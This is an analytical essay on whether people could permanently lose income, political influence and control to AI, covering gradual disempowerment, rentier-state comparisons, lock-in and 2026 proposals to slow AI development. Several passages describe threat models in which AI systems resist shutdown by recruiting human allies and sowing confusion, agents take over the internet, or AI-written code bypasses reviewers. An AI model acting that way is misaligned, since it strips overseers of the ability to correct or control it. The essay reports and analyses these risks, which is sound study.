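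In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell returns to the first claim and reports that labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model once automation is advanced enough. But this could change if people wanted more human work as they got richer. If they always spent a tenth of their income on live music, handmade furniture and other things they wanted from a person, labour's share could never fall below a tenth. Wages would then grow with the economy, however cheap computing power became. Nobody knows whether people with a hundred times today's income would spend it that way.

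All these arguments assume that people will still own the machines. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz objects that economic debates about AI often rest on assumptions that nobody states or even notices. Smith himself worries that this one could fail because AI might demand to own its means of production. Shares in an AI company would then protect people no better than wages.

### Catching up without wages

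Today someone who starts with nothing can save part of her wages, and a few people become very rich by starting companies. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end both ways of building wealth. People would have no wages to save, and investors could have AI systems found companies for them. A family that spent its fortune would have almost no way to earn another.

They advise anyone who cares about relative wealth to start accumulating capital before then, preferably in young private AI firms, and to take unusually large risks, adding that "you will probably go bust". Most people could not follow this advice, because private firms usually take money only from large investors, and 42% of Americans owned no shares of any kind in 2022.

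Poor countries could also lose their means of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers with little equipment, so importing machines and methods raised output quickly. If machines can run without workers, a large workforce no longer gives a country that advantage. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly proportional to their starting capital per person.

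Oil and minerals would help some countries, as they already help the Gulf states attract data centres. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries. A country that owns little capital could still get richer in absolute terms if AI made medicine and other goods very cheap, but it would need something to sell in order to buy them.

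Governments could reopen these routes by redistributing capital. Trammell and Patel think taxing the rich would become easier in one way, since nobody would need high pay to motivate them to work hard. Governments would still have to stop capital from moving abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reacts to a tax in one by putting all new investment in the other. The second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after roughly a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but within a year if it earns 100%.

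Governments would therefore have to agree on a tax, and a country that refused might grow so fast that the others could no longer pressure it. Poor countries would also need rich ones to send them some of the revenue, which Trammell and Patel consider even more utopian. Within a rich country, a person with no capital and no wage would depend on her government's willingness to keep taxing the much richer people whose machines did all the work.

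## Political power when people are no longer needed

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and the people who do these things can demand something in return. If AI met these needs instead, a government might have no reason to support its citizens beyond principle, habit or fear of losing an election. Whether people who cannot keep pace with AI would also lose political influence (premise 5) therefore depends on how much of that influence comes from being needed.

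### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They call this *gradual disempowerment*, and it works through the step-by-step replacement of people in the economy, culture and the state. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
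2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, for example by voting, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them.

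The second claim is the most important. It is also easy to overlook, because no society has ever run without its people.

Tax revenue gives a government a selfish reason to look after its citizens. If a girl's education costs the government $100,000 and leads her to pay $300,000 more in tax over her life, even a minister who cares nothing for her has a financial reason to fund it. If AI does the work she would have done, the government would still pay for her education but would not collect the extra tax.

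Governments also depend on people to use force and apply the law. A president who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, perhaps because they have relatives in it. Obedient automated weapons would remove that worry, and AI surveillance might stop the crowd from gathering. Judges and officials can soften a harsh rule when they apply it. If AI wrote and interpreted the rules, they could become too complicated for anyone to use without AI's help.

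Culture needs people too, since an idea spreads only if somebody believes it and passes it on. A cult that kills its followers, for example, usually dies with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people has limited how harmful ideas can become, and that the limit would disappear if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Their small early example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data for later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

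These losses can reinforce each other. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. A heavily automated industry could similarly fund campaigns against rules that protect human jobs, grow richer once those rules were repealed, and spend more on the next campaign. Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people no longer need wages, but they depend on the government for that income. They have to worry that the government will stop paying them, and they lose the leverage taxpayers have when they threaten to withhold money from the state.

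People could lose power without anyone planning it. A minister might take an AI system's advice because it is better than her officials', and a company might let AI choose its suppliers because its rivals do. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist such pressures to lose out to those who don't.

How quickly that happens between countries depends on economic growth. Suppose two countries start equal, but one grows a fifth more slowly because it looks after its people. If it grows 2% a year and its rival grows 2.5%, the rival's economy is only 28% larger after 50 years. If the rates are 20% and 25%, the rival's economy is nearly eight times as large after the same period. Competition is therefore a weak reason to neglect people today but could become a strong one in a very fast-growing economy. Even so, small countries have often kept their independence beside much larger ones.

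People might not notice the early stages, or might enjoy them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a *relative* disempowerment in which people get richer, crime falls and elections continue, but systems that neither voters nor politicians can follow make the real decisions. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get food or energy. Even relative disempowerment would make premise 5 true, because people would have lost influence.

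### The intelligence curse

Some governments already get much of their money from sources other than their people's work, usually oil, gas or minerals. Political scientists call these *rentier states*. Ordinary people in resource-rich countries often do worse than people in countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago argues in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI that can replace human labour would give governments everywhere the same bad incentives.

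Drago builds on Rudolf Laine's essay *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*, which argues that such AI would reduce society's incentives to care about people while "making existing powers more effective and entrenched". Laine starts from the fact that money cannot easily buy talent today. A billionaire who wants to build rockets still has to find brilliant engineers, recognise their talent, and persuade them to work for him. With AI, anyone who could pay for the computers could copy the best engineer.

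People without money would then find it much harder to rise. Laine fears a comfortable but static society in which people matter because of what their families owned or did before AI arrived. He thinks politics may be one of the ways to rise that AI affects least, since most people will probably still want human politicians.

Laine thinks governments act partly from self-interest, but he also credits moral change since the Enlightenment and the wealth that made it affordable to help the poor. Pensioners are good evidence for these other motives. They do little paid work and would make poor soldiers, yet rich countries spend heavily on them because they vote, workers expect to grow old, and most people think the old deserve support.

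People can therefore have political influence without being useful to the state. But the example of pensioners doesn't show that votes would still count if the state needed none of the voters, because a government that ignored an election today would also have to deal with the workers and soldiers who voted in it.

The comparison with oil depends mainly on governments and employers no longer needing human workers. It is weaker in another respect, because a country that finds oil can live on it for decades, whereas an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. Competition might keep AI cheap and stop any one company from living off its lead. That would help customers, but it would not make governments or employers need human workers again.

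### Testing the comparison with oil states

From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that autocrats build welfare states when they have good reason to fear a revolt.

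Norway avoided the curse in another way. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and it put its oil money into a public fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic when AI starts to replace their workers. But only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies. Qatar, which Barnett and colleagues offered as a model for life without wages, gives its citizens no vote on who governs them.

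Norway is also only a partial test. Oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue, and Norwegians staff the police, the army, the hospitals and much of the oil industry. A Norwegian government that cancelled elections would need all of these people to keep working. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can survive a large income that few people work for. It doesn't show whether a democracy could survive AI that can also do the work of teachers, police and civil servants, because no country has yet had a resource that could do that.

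Oman's experience is even less reassuring. If its rulers were generous because they feared a revolt, AI surveillance and weapons could remove that reason. AI also would not run out as oil eventually does, so rulers who relied on it would lack one reason that oil states have to develop other industries and educate people to work in them.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for showing societies that slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In these scenarios, each loss of influence leads to another, but Jedlička points out that a loss can also make people angry enough to stop the next one. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are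 highly skilled, which may help them organise.

People can also react to something before it happens. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of overwhelmingly powerful AI could similarly cause a political upheaval before such AI exists, and that the upheaval might prevent anyone from building it. He calls this a "social singularity". He also expects regions to respond differently. The European Union, for example, has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies use AI.

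His criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they mostly describe the pressures against doing so and say little about unions, parties or civil conflict. Yet some of the examples of resistance also support their argument. The British government hanged some of the Luddites and sent thousands of soldiers against them. Hollywood writers were able to win limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed writers. If strikes work for that reason, resistance to AI is more likely to succeed now than after AI can replace people.

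Human influence may not last even in countries that limit AI to protect it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these countries would become weaker than countries that do not, which would matter if the stronger countries interfered with them.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a failed uprising can strengthen the government that suppresses it, and that people might lose influence gradually for a long time before any unrest began. His critique is a good reason to expect a more violent and less predictable path than gradual scenarios describe, but it leaves open whether people would still have power at the end.

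### Slow adoption and legal authority

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work even when a new technology is ready. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. In their view, more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

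Slow adoption would help democracies correct their mistakes. A change that takes 30 years gives American voters at least seven presidential elections in which to react, while one that takes three years may give them none. American firms still make limited use of AI, which fits slow adoption better than a sudden transformation. But if AI replaced officials, soldiers and workers over 50 years, people could end up with as little influence as if it had taken five. Companies can choose to pay to keep people in control, but the software company that let AI-written code bypass its reviewers chose not to.

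People might also keep legal authority over AI however capable it became, as shareholders do over managers. The law could say that only people may vote, hold office or own companies. Henry VI became king of England before he was one, and nobles governed in his name until he took over at fifteen. They were far more capable than a baby, but enough of them had reasons to respect his title.

People can keep a legal title and still lose the power attached to it. For most of seven centuries, Japan's emperors kept their throne while shoguns, officially their military deputies, governed the country. Property can lose its political value too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This could happen even if they kept their land, because other kinds of wealth grew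 faster.

Suppose a parliament has the legal right to reject a budget that an AI system has written. That right is of little use if no member can find the budget's mistakes and no one left at the finance ministry can write another. Parliament could use it more effectively if the ministry kept enough experts to prepare an alternative, even one slightly worse than the AI's. The ministry would have to pay those experts even in years when the AI's budget was fine.

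### What people already hand over to chatbots

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal loss of control in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team includes Anthropic staff and two researchers who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really her own, or acts against her values.

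Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for such harm. Severe cases included an AI system confirming a user's delusions, and users letting AI make all their moral judgements or make decisions across many parts of their lives.

| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
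| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, a chatbot would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, but in under 1% of those about software.

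Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them higher than average. Users who seemed to have acted against their values gave lower ratings, often because they regretted what they had done. Training models only to please users in the moment might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts and a model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Choosing the answers that model scored highest did not make harmful answers much more or less common.

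An AI model did most of the classification. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The study also covers only one company's chatbot and treats each conversation separately, so it usually does not show what users did afterwards. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

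Sharma and colleagues say that the society-wide loss Kulveit's team describes could happen with or without the kind they measured, and would be more permanent, structural and pervasive. A citizen might understand the world perfectly and always act on her own values, yet have no influence over a government that did not need her. So neither the low rates nor the worrying conversations in their study are evidence of whether gradual disempowerment has begun or will happen.

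The study suggests one way that personal losses could add up to a loss for society. Before AI replaces people outright, people working with AI will compete against people working without it. If those with AI win because they are faster, but let it make the value judgements, more of a society's laws, news and art could stop reflecting what people care about, even though people still nominally produced them.

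### Whether governments can keep pace

A government may want to protect people and still act too slowly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, just over 39 months later. ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If it kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 900-fold while lawmakers wrote another law that took as long.

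AI could speed up some of this work by drafting clauses, finding conflicts with existing laws and sorting through thousands of public comments. Kulveit and colleagues note that it could also let governments introduce new regulations almost instantly. But suppose drafting and analysis take 9 of the 39 months. Even if AI did both instantly, the law would still take 30 months, because people would still have to negotiate, consult and vote.

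Some of that delay is waste, but some of it gives people affected by a law time to learn about it and object. A bill that went from first draft to final vote in an afternoon would keep up with AI, but voters would have no chance to influence the bill. Parliament could instead set broad aims and let a regulator use AI to adjust the details every week. That would be faster but would also move decisions from elected politicians to officials and the AI systems that advise them.

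Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests, which could let many more people take part in fast negotiations. The delegates would help only if they represented people faithfully, and a voter with a hundred decisions to check each week could not easily tell whether her delegate did.

Lawmakers can partly avoid having to keep up with AI by writing rules that do not depend on what it can do. A rule that a company must pay for any harm its AI system causes needs no update when the system improves. But courts must still be able to work out what caused the harm, and the company would pay only afterward, which is too late if no payment could put the harm right.

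### Power passing to AI or to a few people

People could also lose power to other people. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a *tail risk*, an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He thinks AI could differ from earlier automation because it replaces thinking, can spread worldwide, has uses in every industry and matters to national security. But he thinks it might also bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

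Even brutal dictators have needed guards, generals and tax collectors, who could desert them. A small group in command of capable AI might need hardly anyone. A coup would be easier if it required the agreement of five people instead of 5,000. But software could also make a coup harder if developers built military systems that would not operate without approval from both parliament and a court.

For an ordinary citizen, it might make little difference at first whether AI systems or a few people had taken power, but it could matter more later. Human rulers grow old, quarrel and have children who may disagree with them, all of which have helped bring down past regimes. A group of AI systems might have none of these weaknesses. But well-designed AI might also treat people better than a cruel ruler would.

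The remedies can also conflict. Developers want systems that reliably obey the people in charge, so that power doesn't pass to AI. They also want systems that refuse some orders, such as an order to arrest the judges of the supreme court, so that power doesn't pass to a few people. A system that always obeyed would be very useful in a coup, but one that decided for itself which orders were lawful would have some power of its own.

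Armies face the same problem with soldiers. Many democracies make soldiers swear loyalty to a constitution instead of a leader, and let courts decide afterwards whether a soldier was right to refuse an order. For an AI equivalent, people would need to agree beforehand which orders a system must refuse, then test that it refuses those orders and obeys the rest.

Power could also pass to a few people first and to AI later. Like everyone else, these rulers would be under pressure to let AI decide more, in their case because of competition with rival states, and they would depend on AI for information about what it was doing. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state in which even the politicians who officially make decisions no longer influence them. A group that took power by replacing its officials with AI might have nobody left who could warn it that it was losing control.

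## What would make the loss permanent, and whether slowing AI would prevent it

Premise 6 is that people could not undo their loss by any means they still had. This depends on whether they would lose the means of recovery along with their income, influence or control. For example, a country that has lost its finance experts can train new ones, unless it has also lost the power to decide whom to train.

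### How a loss could become irreversible

A skill can be lost when the last people who have it retire or die. Suppose hospitals stopped training surgeons in 2030, when the youngest was 30. If surgeons work until 65, the last one would retire in 2065, and until then they could still teach others. Afterwards, beginners would have books, recordings and perhaps AI teachers, but no working surgeon to learn from. The loss of a skill is therefore slow, and people can reverse it for as long as someone or something will teach them.

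Dependence on AI could trap people much sooner. Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply, the city can manage without the system for three days, and human operators need three years of training. The city can't safely switch the system off until it has trained operators. It could train them while the system kept running, but it would have to pay for both, and whoever controlled the system would have to allow it. If AI also ran the electricity grid, the hospitals and the food deliveries, the city would have to train people to run those too.

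AI systems might also resist. Paul Christiano said in his second Hinton Lecture that such systems could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut them down, they could spread so much confusion that ordinary people couldn't tell whether AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. Soldiers and voters who can't agree on who is to blame are unlikely to act together.

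Losing bargaining power is worse than losing a skill, because people use bargaining power to recover other things. A welder whose skills are out of date can strike for retraining if her employer still needs her. If the employer no longer needs her, she has lost both her wage and her means of demanding it back. Taxpayers and soldiers likewise lose bargaining power when their government no longer depends on them.

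### Institutions that could last for millions of years

Oppressive governments have so far always ended. Rulers die, officials disobey, foreign armies invade, and new generations adopt new values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove these causes of change. By *lock-in* they mean an event after which far fewer long-term futures remain possible. Their argument has four steps:

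1. AI could preserve an institution's goals exactly. Computers can correct copying errors and store copies in many places. A stored AI mind could also say how the goals apply to a new situation, which a written constitution cannot do.
2. AI could carry out the goals faithfully. If AI systems did all the work, the institution would not depend on officials who wanted something else.
3. The institution could stop its goals from drifting. It could restart an AI system from its original state whenever a hard question arose, or have many systems vote.
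4. If the institution began with uncontested economic and military power, it could keep it. It could watch everyone closely enough to stop them building rival weapons or a rival institution.

They conclude that such an institution could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years, until it ran out of resources or met a stronger alien civilisation. It would need AI that could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but not superintelligence.

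Voting is one way the third step might work. If each of 11 systems has a 1% chance of misreading the founders' wishes, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong in fewer than one in a billion decisions. Finnveden and colleagues limit this remedy to drift that is effectively random, since a vote can't correct a mistake that all the systems share. They also consider banning any reasoning that could change the institution's values, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

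Finnveden and colleagues focus on what would be feasible and say little about whether anyone would want it. Their argument also assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If developers fail at this but keep building more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues think people could permanently lose power to AI anyway. Such systems might be unable to control their own successors, which could make the world very unstable, but that instability would not necessarily return power to people.

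Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. *AGI and Lock-in* is far more thorough, but the fourth step of its argument assumes that one institution already dominates the world. If several powers remained, each could threaten the others' stability.

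A loss that lasted about a hundred years could be permanent for everyone now alive. An institution has an even chance of surviving that long if its yearly risk of collapse is about 1 in 145, compared with about 1 in 1.4 million for an even chance of surviving a million years. Ordinary dynasties have lasted more than a century without AI.

### Ways back

Japan fell behind and recovered. It could not defeat the American warships that arrived in 1853, and treaties with Western powers soon took away its control over its import taxes and its right to try foreigners in its courts. Japan hired foreign engineers and teachers, sent students abroad, and built a modern army and industry. It ended the foreign courts in 1899 and regained full control of its import taxes in 1911.

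People who had fallen behind AI might copy part of Japan's approach. They could hire AI systems as teachers and advisers, and rival AI companies or countries might compete for their support, as Western powers competed for influence in Asia. But Japan kept its own government throughout, and its students could become as good as their teachers. People may never match AI, and if AI kept improving during the half-century that Japan needed to catch up, they would have to recover some other way.

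Native Americans suffered a much more lasting loss. In 1887 the United States Congress began dividing up reservation land, and by 1934 Native American holdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Settlers wanted Native Americans' land much more than their labour and came to outnumber them many times over, so Native Americans had little to bargain with. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken a century earlier, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land.

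The comparison with European settlers and Native Americans is worrying because AI systems, like the settlers, could outnumber the existing population and have no need of its work. But diseases from Europe had killed a large share of Native Americans, and the settlers did not depend on them for food or power, whereas people still own the computers that AI runs on. This suggests that people should use that advantage while they have it. Redistribution may be an incomplete remedy because payments can replace lost income without returning control.

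A revolt could win back control, but only if the people or machines in charge still depended on enough human soldiers, officials or workers. Retraining could help make these people needed again, as long as they could learn to do something that AI did not already do more cheaply.

Developers could also build AI systems that return power to people. For example, a system running a city might have to train human staff and accept a vote every ten years on whether to replace it. Finnveden and colleagues include democratic decision-making among the goals that a stable institution could preserve, so methods that could shut people out could also be used to protect their right to change their minds. However, people would have to build in that protection before they lost control. Afterwards, they could not secure it themselves, and premise 6 would be true in the sense that matters to them.

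### Proposals to slow AI down

Slowing AI would give people longer to prepare such protections. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The speed-up in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

He thinks slowing AI development would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show how dangerous systems behave. Studying them would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and break into computers, so researchers could learn a great deal from another year or two of studying them.

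Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei links his phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name by employees of AI companies.

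According to Christiano and Wiblin, Christiano's third Hinton Lecture covered transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and what slowing down would involve. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down later, when it matters. In *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise someone could steal a very capable system just as its developer decided it was too dangerous to use.

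In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that people should not build AI that matches or exceeds the top human level in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high levels of all three. A chess program is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but not very autonomous. He thinks people can manage systems with only one or two of these properties, which he calls *Tool AI*.

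To enforce this, Aguirre proposes that governments track the computing power used for AI and cap how much anyone may use to train or run a system. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, while those who built more limited tools would face lighter rules. Humanity could still choose to build more independent systems later, but only once it knew how to do so safely.

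Aguirre's proposal would protect human control better than human jobs. A company could still use a tool to do the work of nine people and keep a tenth person to supervise it. Aguirre accepts that tools would be highly disruptive, and wants new ways of sharing the benefits.

### What companies and governments have done

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to research more capable ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving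 its models to security and safety work, and that more than 100 other employees are also moving. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, so it will recover some of the lost time.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, prevents AI from building its successors without people, and controls the pace of progress. These steps fall well short of a halt, and he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

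OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. It argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. If governments enforced them, premise 2 would be false for as long as the limits held.

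OpenAI's preferred measure is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. But language models passed people at this kind of prediction years ago, when they were still much worse than people at most work. Perplexity can therefore be used to compare models, but it doesn't measure how far they are ahead of people at anything that matters. OpenAI would combine it with other tests, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the system.

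Other companies and governments have been less willing to slow down. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. European leaders held their first summit devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November and invited Geoffrey Hinton to brief them on its dangers. But Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that they came mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, although his government has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

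### What a delay buys

If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a one-year halt would mean three fewer doublings. A 16-hour horizon would still be 16 hours at the end of the year, instead of 128. If progress then resumed at the old rate, AI would reach every later level a year late.

Anthropic's six-week delay amounts to about a third of a doubling. Waiting after every new model would have a larger effect because the delays would add up. The table assumes that each model takes four months to build, doubles the horizon, and cannot be used to develop the next one until the wait is over. It also assumes that all other work stops during the wait, so the table exaggerates the effect.

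| Wait after each model | Time per doubling | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8 times |
| 14 days | 4.5 months | 6.5 times |
| 60 days | 6 months | 4 times |
| 90 days | 7 months | 3.3 times |

Even the longest of these waits would only return progress to roughly its pace between 2019 and 2025, one doubling every seven months.

A delay would help only if people used the time to prepare. Suppose human reviewers can check the work of systems with horizons of up to 64 hours, and the best system is now at 16. If horizons double every four months, the best system will reach the reviewers' limit in eight months. A one-year halt would postpone that to 20 months from now, but if nothing else changed in the meantime, people would be no better prepared.

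Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a way to check AI's work that, like Lean for proofs, works no matter how capable the system is. They would have about a 7% chance of finding it before reviewers fail without the halt, and 16% with it. Moving more researchers to the problem during the halt would raise the chance further. A one-year halt could therefore change the outcome permanently, though in this example it probably wouldn't.

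Other preparations take longer than a year. The European Union needed more than three years to pass its AI Act, and a child's education takes many years. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also describes political institutions as slow. A government could still do some useful things within a year, such as keeping enough human operators to run the water supply.

### Rivals who do not stop

Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. If only American companies halted for a year, they could therefore lose their whole lead. If the danger is that one country gains lasting power over the others, the halt might only change which country that is. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can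 shape the rules for AI.

Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead over China and using some of it to work on safety. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to protect models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if China had to advance the frontier itself instead of following others.

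This answer makes an agreement with China harder to reach. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global rule-making. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, democracies cannot manage them alone. It proposes a United Nations process that would draw on arms control, in which countries have verified agreements with rivals they did not trust.

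Both countries have a reason to agree to slow down if the main danger is losing control to AI, since neither would benefit from being first to build a system that escaped. They have less reason if each expects its own system to stay obedient. The objection about rivals is therefore strongest against a long halt by one country, and much weaker against six weeks of security work that makes its models harder to steal.

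### Enforcement

A government could enforce a limit on computing power more easily than a limit on algorithms. Aguirre thinks caps on computing power are practical because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, and they could build the limits into the hardware. But a fixed cap would become looser as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, then after four years the cap would allow the equivalent of 81 times as much training. Christiano's pause on algorithms would prevent this, but an inspector can't easily tell whether a researcher has found a better algorithm.

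Mowshowitz supports audits and embedded evaluators but doubts they have enough power yet. He thinks a company could satisfy the wording of a risk-report law while revealing little, and says AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei wants to control AI without explaining who would control the regulators. He also expects that if only rich companies can afford to comply with the rules, the rules will protect those companies from competition. These objections are good reasons for courts and legislatures to supervise a regulator, but they apply to most regulation of powerful industries, including nuclear power and banking.

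Developers might also slow public releases without slowing research. Elon Musk expects research to continue but says companies could withhold new capabilities from public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That could reduce misuse by criminals, but it would do little to stop power from concentrating, because a few companies would have systems far ahead of any that outsiders could study or use to defend themselves.

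### Whether waiting is worth it

Tondapu, who runs a software company, argues in *Is AI slipping beyond human control?* that slowing development without strengthening the systems around AI "would only postpone the problem". He wants strict limits on what AI agents may access and do without permission. People could add many of those limits without slowing AI, but slowing it would give them more time to find out which ones work.

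Christiano worries that slowing AI development later will be hard. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting a slowdown during an intelligence explosion to be "very costly and painful", partly because the systems might leak or be stolen. People who wait for clear proof of danger may not get it until it is too late to act.

Delaying AI also means that some people die whom it could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would result in about six million more deaths. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Aguirre replies that Tool AI could provide much of the same medical progress. If he is right, governments could restrict autonomous general systems without losing most new treatments, but nobody knows how much slower the research would be.

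In this example, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in a thousand. We can't do the same calculation for a loss that people would survive, because they disagree about how many lives it would be worth giving up to keep control of their future. A society that slows down too much can speed up again later, but it can't undo a permanent loss of control. Speeding up later would still not help the people who had died in the meantime.
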